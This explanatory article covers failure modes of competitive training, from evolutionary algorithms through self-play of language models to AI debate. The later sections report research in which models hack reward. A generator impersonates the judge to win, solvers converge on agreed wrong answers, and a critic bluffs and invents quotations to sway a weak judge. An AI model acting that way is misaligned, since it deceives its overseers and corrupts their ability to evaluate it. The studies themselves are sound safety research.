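# Coevolutionary pathologies in self-play, AI debate and adversarial training

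## How can competition between learners fail to produce progress?

Evolutionary algorithms search for solutions by keeping a population of candidates, copying the better ones with small random changes (mutations), discarding the rest and repeating. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores candidates against a fixed standard, but competitive coevolution scores them by their results against opponents that are also evolving. The candidates may play games such as chess, or some may pose problems for others to solve. Researchers took up the method in the early 1990s and soon found several characteristic failures, which they came to call pathologies. Populations kept returning to earlier strategies (cycling), became so mismatched that results no longer separated better candidates from worse ones (disengagement), grew good at one thing at the expense of the rest (overspecialisation), or settled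 into poor play that neither side could gain by leaving (a mediocre stable state).

Several later methods of training AI systems also rely on competition between learners. In self-play a model trains against copies of itself, in AI debate two models argue before a judge, and in adversarial training one model looks for inputs on which another fails. It is easiest to see how the pathologies arise in much smaller games, where an observer can work out which learners are really improving.

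### Relative and objective fitness

A candidate's relative fitness is its score against its current opponents. Its objective fitness is its quality by a fixed outside standard, which the algorithm usually cannot measure. Relative fitness is appealing because outside standards are hard to write down. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on these problems, gives the example of tennis, where it is difficult to define a good player but easy to count victories.

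One way to compare candidates is to count their wins against a fixed panel of opponents. If the panel is far too weak or far too strong, every candidate gets the same score. If the opponents share a weakness, such as all being right-handed, candidates can win just by exploiting it. Letting the opponents evolve gives some protection against shared weaknesses, since opponents that lose because of one leave few offspring, but it doesn't help when the whole panel is too weak or too strong.

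In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis used coevolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted a network that could sort any list of sixteen items in as few comparisons as possible. He first scored the networks on randomly generated lists, and the search stopped at 64 comparisons. It stalled partly because of local optima, which are designs that no small change improves. The tests had also stopped being useful, because after a few generations most of the networks could sort most of the lists. Hillis then let the lists evolve too, favoring those that the networks failed to sort. This search found a network of 61 comparisons. The best network then known, designed by hand, used 60.

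Hillis could also measure objective fitness directly, which most users of coevolution cannot do. Cartlidge recounts that Hillis ran the leading network on the complete set of test inputs at the end of each generation, but the algorithm selected on relative fitness alone.

### Why a rising score proves nothing

Without such a check, the obvious plot, each population's average score over time, does not reliably show whether the learners are improving. Cartlidge compares this to school exams. By 2003 the pass rate for A-levels, the school-leaving exams of England and Wales, had risen for 21 years in a row, which could mean that students were getting better or that the exams were getting easier. Similarly, a learner's score against changing opponents can rise because the learner improved, because the opponents got worse, or because both got worse but the opponents did so faster. It can also stay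 at 50 per cent for the whole run while both sides improve enormously. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless".

In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a better graph, the "current individual against ancestral opponent", or CIAO, plot. After a run, the experimenter matches the best player from each generation against the best opponent from that generation and every earlier one. Each cell in a grid shows the result of one contest as a shade. If players improve steadily, they beat their opponents' distant ancestors by wider margins than recent ones, and the grid shades smoothly from dark to light. If the populations are cycling, the current player might beat opponents from ten generations ago, lose to those from twenty and beat those from thirty, which produces diagonal bands.

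To see whether real cycling produces these bands, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of twenty rock-paper-scissors players. Each player consisted of three probabilities, one per move. When one population leaned towards paper, scissors gained an advantage in the other. That gave rock an advantage in the first, then paper in the second, and so on. A full cycle took about 40 generations. Diagonal bands appeared, but they were only really clear after Cartlidge and Bullock filtered the image.

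Of 22 plots found in the literature, eight showed smooth progress, four showed a nearly uniform grid and ten showed an irregular patchwork, termed "tartan". None showed regular bands. Some researchers had read the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling, but in the rock-paper-scissors experiments either irregular cycling or random drift could produce it. A smooth gradient is therefore reasonable evidence that later players beat their opponents' ancestors, but a patchwork alone is weak evidence for either cycling or drift.

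### The numbers game and disengagement

In 2001 Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied coevolution in a game where each player is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins, so a player's objective fitness is easy to see. They used two populations of 25 players and scored each player in contests against a sample of the other population. Both populations climbed to the maximum when each player faced fifteen opponents, but they repeatedly disengaged when each player faced only one. Noble describes the experiments in a set of lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, and Cartlidge also describes them.

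Suppose each player is a string of 100 binary digits, and the player with more ones wins a contest. If every player in population A has more than 80 ones and every player in population B has fewer than 70, A's players win every contest against B's. A player in B with 69 ones then gets the same score as one with 40, and selection in both populations becomes random. Strong players tend to get worse as a result. In a string with 90 ones, a random change is nine times as likely to remove a one as to add one, so without selection the count drifts back towards 50.

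Cartlidge deliberately induced disengagement by biasing one population's mutations so that three in four produced a one. Each player faced five opponents. In a typical run, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175, and again between 250 and 500. Each time, the favoured population drifted back towards 75 ones and the other towards 50, until they re-engaged by chance. When nine in ten of the favoured population's mutations produced a one, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and did not re-engage. Larger populations and larger samples made disengagement rarer but did not eliminate it.

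Selection does not correct the problem, and in fact tends to make it worse. Shortly before contact breaks, a few players on the stronger side still lose now and then. Those players are the only ones whose contests separate the better opponents from the worse, and they are also the lowest scorers on their own side, so they leave the fewest offspring. (A remedy called reduced virulence works on this point, by rewarding players for winning less than everything.)

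Cartlidge proposed a classification of several forms of disengagement. In full disengagement, the members of a population would all score the same against any choice of current opponents. A weaker, contingent form arises when players get identical scores only because of the opponents they happened to draw. Sampling one opponent per player presumably makes this form more likely, because each score then depends on a single contest, even if other opponents would have separated the players.

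Disengagement can also be asymmetrical, with one side at the optimum while the other drifts. Once every sorting network is perfect, all test lists are equally unable to expose a fault, so the lists drift, though a network that develops a fault may still be penalized. Similarly, when one poker player learns to reveal nothing, all the opponent's ways of reading signals become equally useless, but the player may do worse if they start giving signals again. In the sorting case, the drift is harmless at first because the networks are already perfect. It may later cause harm, because drifting lists tend to become easier to sort, and then faults in the networks go unpunished.

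### Overspecialisation and intransitivity

Watson and Pollack's other variants gave each player ten numbers instead of one. Objectively, the best player has the maximum value, 10, for every number. The variants differ only in which number decides a contest.

In one variant of the game, each player has ten numbers, and the number on which the two players differ most decides the winner. Suppose a generalist has 5 on everything, for a total of 50, and a specialist has 9 on the first number and 2 on the rest, for a total of 27. They differ by 4 on the first number and by 3 on each of the others, so the specialist wins. A player therefore gains more from increasing one lead than from improving its nine weak numbers. In Noble's account, the populations specialised in a few numbers at a time and no true generalists evolved. Cartlidge gives a tennis equivalent, in which a population faces opponents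 with slow reactions. Its players hit the ball harder and harder, neglect accuracy and stamina, and are then helpless against an all-round player.

The other variant compares two players on the number where they are most alike. This makes the game intransitive, so A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, even when each player has only two numbers.

| Contest | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Deciding number | Winner |
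|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) against (0,2) | 1 | 2 | first | (1,0) |
| (0,2) against (3,1) | 3 | 1 | second | (0,2) |
| (3,1) against (1,0) | 2 | 1 | second | (3,1) |

A search might start at (3,1) and replace its player whenever a challenger wins. The challenger (0,2) beats (3,1), and then (1,0) beats (0,2). Each new player has beaten the one it replaced, but the player's total has fallen from 4 to 2 to 1. If (3,1) is the next challenger, it beats (1,0), and the search returns to its starting player.

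That sequence is possible, but nothing described so far makes it likely. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) distinguishes intransitivity from cycling. Intransitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors, is a property of the game and exists even if nobody adapts, while cycling is a property of a search through the game's strategies. Cycling doesn't always require an intransitive game. Cartlidge points out that players gain nothing from beating opponents who are no longer around, so a population can lose an old skill, and the strategy that the skill used to defeat can then succeed again.

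### When an intransitive game still allows progress

In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals use a proof to determine how often a search in an intransitive game goes backwards under the simplest possible algorithm. The algorithm keeps a single player, which is a point in the plane. A mutation proposes a random point within distance 1, and the new point replaces the old one if it beats it. The proof covers games in which the winner depends only on the displacement between the two points, so the same moves win from every position.

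The points that beat the current player make up its winning region. The average accepted move, *E*, is the vector from the current player to the centre of mass of this region. After *n* accepted moves, the expected displacement is *nE*, while the random scatter around it grows only with the square root of *n*. If *E* is not zero, the expected displacement eventually becomes much larger than the scatter, and the player travels in the direction of *E* at a constant average speed.

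The two-number game above falls under this theorem. The winning moves form three slices of the circle around the player. One slice is a quarter of the circle and contains the moves that raise both numbers. The other two are eighths and contain the moves that lower one number by more than they raise the other. Every move in the two small slices reduces the player's total, and together these slices have the same area as the large one, so half of all accepted moves are steps backwards. But a backward step lowers the total by only about 0.35 on average, while a forward step raises it by about 0.85, for a net gain of roughly 0.25 per accepted move. Both steps down in the example, from (3,1) to (0,2) and from (0,2) to (1,0), point into the small slices (the contest rule ignores scale, so the same triangle can be shrunk to fit within a distance of 1). Runs of such steps will happen from time to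 time, but the player's total still rises in the long run.

In other games, the simple algorithm fails to make progress. One such game has three winning slices, to the north-east, north-west and south, alternating with three losing ones. If all six are equal, the moves cancel, *E* is zero and the player wanders at random, repeatedly returning near its old positions. If the southern winning slice and the losing slice opposite it are narrower than the others, the average move points due north, into the losing slice. Each new player still beats its parent, but the probability that it loses to a distant ancestor approaches one. Funes and Pujals call this type of game deceptive. They also note that exact balance has probability zero among all possible games, so the algorithm nearly always drifts in some direction. This is less reassuring in practice, because people often design games to be balanced,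 such as rock-paper-scissors.

Picking the winner of a tournament among many mutants, instead of using a single mutant, concentrates the moves in the largest winning slice, provided one slice is larger than the others. According to Funes and Pujals, this cures deception but does not help in a balanced game. They also studied bounded spaces, where a best player can exist in a corner. In an intransitive game, the algorithm gets close to such a corner but never settles there, because most of the large winning slice falls outside the boundary as the player approaches, and a growing share of the remaining moves fall in the backward slices.

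This is hard to reconcile with Watson and Pollack's result. Noble reports that in their ten-number version of the same game, competition could lower objective fitness, and that selection, rather than random drift, caused the fall. Funes and Pujals study one player in an unbounded plane, where mutations are equally likely in every direction and a child replaces its parent only by beating it. Watson and Pollack used two populations, capped every number, and encoded players as strings of binary digits in which most changes to a good player make it worse. Their players never met their own parents or siblings, but competed for offspring through their results against the other population. In an intransitive game, the player with the better record against that population may well lose to the one it displaces. Neither result shows which of these differences turned progress into decline, but together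 they show that an intransitive game does not necessarily make the search cycle.

### Mediocre stable states

Populations can also stop improving while they are still bad at the game. Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess players who meet in pairs and take turns playing White. If every player deliberately loses when playing Black, everyone wins half of their games without having to play well.

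A player who stopped deliberately losing as Black would be no worse off and might win some games. The arrangement is therefore not obviously a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. It lasts only if the available changes are too small to help, for example because a population that always resigns as Black has lost whatever skill it had at defending. The players then stay where they are because useful mutations are scarce, much as at a local optimum in ordinary evolution.

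In a coin-guessing game, one population generates sequences of heads and tails and the other predicts them. Ideal play is for generators to act as fair coins and predictors to guess at random, in which case each side wins half the time. But the predictors can also split into two groups, one that always guesses heads and one that always guesses tails. Against an evenly split population, every generator wins half its contests whatever it produces, and against a fair generator every predictor does the same, so the scores match those of ideal play. Cartlidge calls this collusive disengagement, because the split among the predictors has removed the signal between the populations. These populations can't drift freely as fully disengaged ones can, because mutants that leave their group can be punished.

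Each predictor plays badly on its own. For example, one that always guesses heads loses every toss to a generator that always produces tails. It is less clear that the population as a whole has failed, because a player who picks a member at random for each toss guesses heads and tails equally often, which is optimal play.

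## Does self-play show the same failures?

One of the earliest successes of self-play was in backgammon. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro trained one neural network on moves chosen by a human expert, and another on the results of thousands of games against itself. The self-taught network began by playing almost at random but eventually became the stronger player. A later version with some hand-crafted features, TD-Gammon, played at world master level.

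### Why self-play worked in backgammon

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair suspected that the success of Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, was due in large part to the game itself, though most people credited his learning algorithm. To test this, they tried a far cruder algorithm on backgammon. *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* describes a network with about 4,000 weights, all starting at zero, that rates positions. The player chooses the legal move that leads to the highest-rated one. In each generation, the algorithm adds a little random noise to the champion's weights and plays this mutant against the champion.

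At first, any mutant that won more than half of its games became the new champion. The networks improved quickly and then became mediocre, because a handful of backgammon games is too few to tell a better player from a lucky one. Pollack and Blair therefore played the games in pairs, using the same dice rolls with the order of play reversed, and moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards those of a winning challenger.

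A challenger now had to win three games out of four. By 20,000 generations the champion was winning about 33% of its games against PUBEVAL, a strong program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, but then its results faltered. Meanwhile, challengers were succeeding more often, which surprised Pollack and Blair. They reasoned that small changes to a good network leave most of its moves the same, so many mutants are about as good as the champion and can beat it by luck, which makes the champion drift. This resembles the weaker form of disengagement, in which players seem equally good only because each has played too few games.

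It helped to make challengers win a larger share of their games. Pollack and Blair raised the requirement from three out of four games to five out of six after 10,000 generations, and to seven out of eight after 70,000. If games were independent, a challenger only as good as the champion would win at least three out of four 31% of the time, at least five out of six 11% of the time, and at least seven out of eight less than 4% of the time. By generation 100,000 the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL. It had also improved almost steadily against saved networks from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, so there was no sign of cycling.

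Blair and Pollack use what they call the "meta-game of learning" to explain why self-play had worked less well in many other games. Suppose a game has two kinds of position, X and Y. A player who is good at X gains by steering towards X, and the more often games go there, the more useful it is to be good at X. An opponent can break this loop by becoming good at X too, which reduces the advantage of steering there. But if both players can steer, they may both keep choosing X, and neither is penalised for playing Y badly. They then overspecialise and stay in a mediocre stable state. Repeated draws or taking turns to give away easy wins can have the same effect.

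Backgammon makes such arrangements difficult. It has no draws, the dice push games into positions that neither player chose, and a player who tries to lose may still win. To measure how often a losing side could recover, Blair and Pollack played out positions from the final network's games against itself, using 200 different dice sequences for each. While the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%. A player could therefore learn something from the outcome of almost any position.

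They offered this as a conjecture and did not test it by changing the rules of backgammon. Self-play has since produced very strong players of chess and Go, which have no dice, so dice cannot be necessary, though some other source of variety may be. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaZero, which learned both games by self-play, adds random noise to its exploration of moves.

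### When beating the latest version is not enough

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) observes that self-play assumes a player who beats the latest version would also beat all the earlier ones. Where this holds, self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent. The learner never outgrows its opponent, because the opponent is a copy of the learner and so is always about as strong.

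Their "disc game" shows what happens when the assumption fails. Each player is a point in a disc, and player *v* scores *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁ against player *w*, where a positive score is a win. For a given *w*, this is the dot product of *v* with (*w*₂, −*w*₁), which is *w* rotated 90 degrees clockwise. The best response to any player away from the centre is therefore the point on the edge of the disc 90 degrees clockwise from that player. If the disc has radius 1 and the learner starts at (1,0), four successive best responses return it to that point.

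| Current player | Best response | Its score against the current player | Its score against (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (0,−1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0,−1) | (−1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1,0) | (0,1) | 1 | −1 |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | 1 | 0 |

Every new player beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, but the third new player loses to the original by the same margin. Smaller training steps would only slow the learner's movement around the disc. The player at the centre ties with everyone, but a learner that starts anywhere else and trains by best response moves to the edge.

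This is pure cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this general type is the sum of a transitive part, in which each player has a fixed strength, and a cyclic part, in which every player's wins and losses cancel out. Most games have both parts, and their cycling is milder. In the two-number game that Funes and Pujals analysed, for example, intransitivity slowed the search but did not stop it.

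Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play in two strongly intransitive games. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. The other game, Lotto, is a continuous relative of Blotto. Given the same training budget, self-play came last of four methods in both games. The other three methods train new players against mixtures of earlier ones. Self-play did worse partly because it outputs only its final player. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every player it had produced, self-play slightly beat two of the other methods in Blotto, which suggests that its earlier players had useful strategies the final one lacked. In Lotto it still came last, but by a smaller margin.

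### Language models that write their own problems

A language model has no natural opponent in mathematics or programming, so recent systems split self-play between a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model plays both roles on coding tasks, and running the code provides the correct answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has no such check. Its problems are mathematics questions in ordinary language, and it uses the solver's own answers as the answer key.

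R-Zero trains two copies of the same model in turn, one as a proposer and the other as a solver. While the proposer trains, the solver's weights are frozen. The proposer writes a question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If a fraction *p* of the answers match the label, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, so it gets 1 if five of the ten answers match, 0.4 if eight do and nothing if all ten do. A penalty lowers the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch. The trained proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers matched the label, and it gets a reward whenever its new answer matches too.

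The proposer's reward peaks when the solver succeeds on half its attempts, because the solver learns by comparing its own attempts at a question. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, they earn the same reward and the solver learns nothing from comparing them. Huang and colleagues cite a lower limit on how much the solver can still learn from a question. The limit is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solver's success rate, and is largest when *p* is one half. The reward rule is a defence against disengagement, and it resembles reduced virulence because a proposer gains little by defeating the solver completely.

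It also means that R-Zero is not a zero-sum game. If the share of matching answers rises from two in ten to five in ten, the solver's average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the proposer's from 0.4 to 1. More importantly, both rewards depend on agreement, and answers that agree can still be wrong. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, makes the related argument that the solver's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a question will teach it to use tools.

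Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks. The questions also became harder, since the first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third's. Qwen3-4B-Base's benchmark scores then fell sharply in the fourth round. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round.

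### Agreement on wrong answers

One possible cause of the decline was incorrect training labels. Using GPT-4o as the judge, Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. But the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were correct by a similar check. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and they suspect that training only on self-written data also reduces variety or amplifies a model's biases. When one network played both roles, its performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct.

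In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested two possible safeguards separately. The proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts the output. One safeguard is a filter that runs each program twice and adds it to the training set only if it works and gives the same output both times. The other is to base rewards on the true output. Without the second safeguard, the solver's reward is the share of its sixteen answers that agree with each other. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, as judged by either the true output or an output the proposer claims is correct. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy programming language whose programs always have a single definite answer.

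| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
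| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

Every combination learned when the filter was on and collapsed in Python when it was off. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, its answers converged on the same wrong output. Within about 200 steps, its reward (relative fitness, in coevolutionary terms) was almost perfect, while its true accuracy (objective fitness) was almost zero.

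This looks more like collusion than an arms race. If all sixteen answers agree on a wrong output, the solver gets the maximum reward, and so does a proposer rewarded for the solver's true error rate. The chess players who deliberately lost as Black had a similar arrangement, but they could still have gained by playing properly. Here no change would raise either role's reward. The comparison is imperfect because the solver's answers agree mainly with one another, and because the model lost skills it had before training, whereas the players in a mediocre stable state may never have been good.

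Grounded rewards failed in Python for a different reason. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or rounding, so even a correct prediction might not match, and the reward stopped separating good answers from bad ones. This is close to disengagement, but it was caused by noisy grading rather than a mismatch in strength. In the toy language, which has no such programs, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting level.

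Pu and colleagues also found that, with the filter off and agreement as the solver's reward, a proposer with access to true outputs made the Python solver collapse faster. They suggest that such a proposer writes clean, well-formed programs, and that the solver's answers converge fastest on these. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. In the toy language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy (38% against 18%). The cause of the faster collapse in Python is still uncertain.

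The filter had to be strict. When it let through 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, though accuracy on separate test problems barely changed. When it let through 40%, test accuracy on the same kind of problem fell to 0.4%. Even a perfect filter did not keep progress going forever, because fewer than 1% of the proposer's late programs qualified for training. The filter also has to run the programs on a computer, which is not possible with R-Zero's questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly reports that systems improve themselves more when they have a stronger way of checking their results.

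### Problems that are hard for the wrong reasons

Reliable checking does not prevent every failure. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, so a false proof could never earn a reward. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver, 3,323 theorems to prove. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but simpler one. The proposer received a higher reward for harder problems, as long as the solver could sometimes prove them.

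Over a long run, the proposer drifted towards long, convoluted statements. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "this or that", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, which gave it more problems to train on, but they did little to help it prove the target theorems.

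Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. They multiplied this score by the difficulty score to set the proposer's reward. The guide kept the problems close to the targets in style and raised the projected long-run share of theorems proved from 65.5% to 67.1%. This 1.6-point gain is modest, given that the researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. They wrote the guide's instructions after reading problems from a long trial run and noting their flaws, so the guide also relied on some human judgement.

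The proposer had overspecialised in one way of earning its reward. Overspecialisation normally makes a learner lose other skills, but here the solver kept improving on the targets even without the guide. Most of the harm was wasted training. Freezing the proposer was worse, because the solver soon mastered everything the frozen proposer could write, much as random lists became too easy for Hillis's sorting networks.

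The same study contains the closest match to disengagement in any of these systems. With a different training algorithm, the solver's attempts at a problem became nearly identical, so it proved most problems either every time or never. The proposer got no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Unlike in the numbers game, where disengagement happened because one side became much stronger, the cause here was the lack of variation in the solver's attempts, and the proposer stalled rather than getting worse.

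### Repetition and lost variety

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions only within a single batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from earlier rounds without penalty. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that it did so increasingly often. They asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three closest earlier questions, and the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. Over the same period, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, almost back to where it had started. The score of a model twice the size fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

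Their remedy stores earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. It translates each question into a short program and compares the programs, which catches questions that differ only in their story. The solver also revisits some old questions. With these changes, repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the smaller model reached 52.6 after five rounds, compared with 49.6 without the penalty and the revisiting of old questions.

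Li and colleagues call the original problem "mode cycling", which is consistent with the success of a memory. But a proposer that never moved on from the same few questions could equally produce a high rate of repeats, and nobody has shown that R-Zero's proposers follow the solver round a loop like the one in the disc game. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) also report ambiguous evidence in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. In a small experiment with coding tasks like those of *Absolute Zero*, they estimated how much learnable structure the model's problems contained, and found that it fluctuated irregularly from round to round instead of rising. As with the tartan plots, this could mean cycling or drift.

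Dineen and colleagues date the loss of variety much earlier. In their version of R-Zero, nearly all of it happened between the first and second rounds. Measures of overlapping wording hardly changed, which may be why the loss had gone unnoticed. They suggest that rules protect games, since a position is usually hard only if it demands good play, whereas a question can make a solver's answers disagree just by being confusing.

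Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random selection of words and word fragments each time the proposer writes a batch of problems, so it can't keep using fixed templates. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average score from 39.4 to 43.8. For the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% raised the score slightly, from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. It also hurt when the proposer was larger than the solver. In a separate test, Dineen and colleagues trained fresh models only on problems whose answers another model had confirmed. The model trained on problems written with dropout still scored higher, 41.3 against 38.2, so the gain came at least partly from the problems themselves.

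A narrowing set of problems, which looks like overspecialisation, may not require a second player. Dineen and colleagues also trained a single model on a fixed set of school mathematics problems, with no proposer, and the entropy (randomness) of its answers still fell from 0.59 to 0.10. With light vocabulary dropout, the final entropy was nearly four times higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore cause at least some of the lost variety in these systems, whether or not the two roles are competing.

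## Do AI debate and adversarial training have the same problems?

When a proposer and a solver are both rewarded for agreement, both can do well while being wrong. Debate is meant to avoid this by making the game zero-sum, so one side gains only what the other loses. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it for questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, or a model trained to imitate one, picks the winner, and both copies train on the verdict. Irving and colleagues advised against also rewarding the debaters for being honest together, because they might then collude on a consistent lie.

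### Honest equilibria and how to reach them

The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater gives a false count of the primes below a million. The debater must also give counts for each half of the range that add up to the total, so at least one of those is false too. The opponent picks a false one, the debater splits that range again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debates like this can settle any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

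This supports the claim that honest play wins at equilibrium. Whether training will reach that equilibrium is a separate question, and Irving and colleagues say they know of no theory that explains why self-play should. In their one experiment, two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only six of them, which raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This doesn't test whether training reaches the equilibrium, because the debaters chose their pixels by searching through possible games and did not learn.

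*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) argues that self-play training is safe because the honest side can always secure a larger expected payoff. But a good strategy can exist without training ever finding it, as in the disc game.

### What the pathologies would look like in debate

Irving and colleagues describe how debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. Both learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither lies, they forget how to expose lies, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. This is a thought experiment, and none of the training experiments described below has produced such a cycle.

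Disengagement could happen if the judge can't follow the arguments, which makes its verdicts mostly noise, or if one side wins every time, which makes its verdicts all the same. Either way, the debaters can't learn which of their arguments were better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate helps a judge, without training the debaters. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, judges did much less checking when they had a critic's arguments to read.

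A mediocre stable state would be a style of argument that wins without informing the judge. If both debaters are equally confident and vague, each wins half the time, just as two excellent debaters would. Such a state could last for two reasons. A better argument might win, but small changes to the model never produce one, so training fails to reach the honest equilibrium. Or the judge might prefer the vague style, which would make it an equilibrium of the game, and better training would only reach it faster.

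### Experiments with trained debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an open 8-billion-parameter model to debate questions about short stories. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts they quoted. At each turn of a practice debate, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training made it more likely to write speeches like the one that left the judge more confident in the answer it was defending.

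Self-play raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. That win rate measures relative fitness and is derived from Elo ratings, which give each player a single strength and so can't represent a cycle. The judge's accuracy, a better sign of progress, rose by 4 percentage points. It did not rise when Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a "consultant" to persuade the judge without an opponent.

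Refutation doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. Judges were right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% when they read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Judges were equally accurate after single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. After training, though, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. Their win rates with the first judge and with a second, unfamiliar one had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently overspecialised in persuading one judge.

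Cycling was unlikely to appear in this experiment because there were only two rounds of training, and each restarted from the same initial model and used all the data collected so far. The experiment also could not show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the debaters had to defend assigned answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. A single model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the generator, which solved each problem, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model with fixed weights voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training, so they could compare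 the generator's reward with its true accuracy.

Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward rose. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%.

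These results required a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured, and won on almost every problem. This resembles disengagement, although Kenton and colleagues do not report measuring a loss of signal. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, "hacking the judge is probably the default result".

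They also looked for cycling, which a steady win rate can hide. They matched each saved generator against critics from 5% of the training run earlier and later, and did the same for each critic. Both roles improved at first, then stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, with no clear cycles. This is the most direct evidence on cycling in debate so far, but the test could miss a faster cycle, and it doesn't show whether late players would lose to much older ones.

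The critic did not become a reliable guide for the judge. Late in training, it rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often criticized ambiguous wording in the problem. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the generator reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness.

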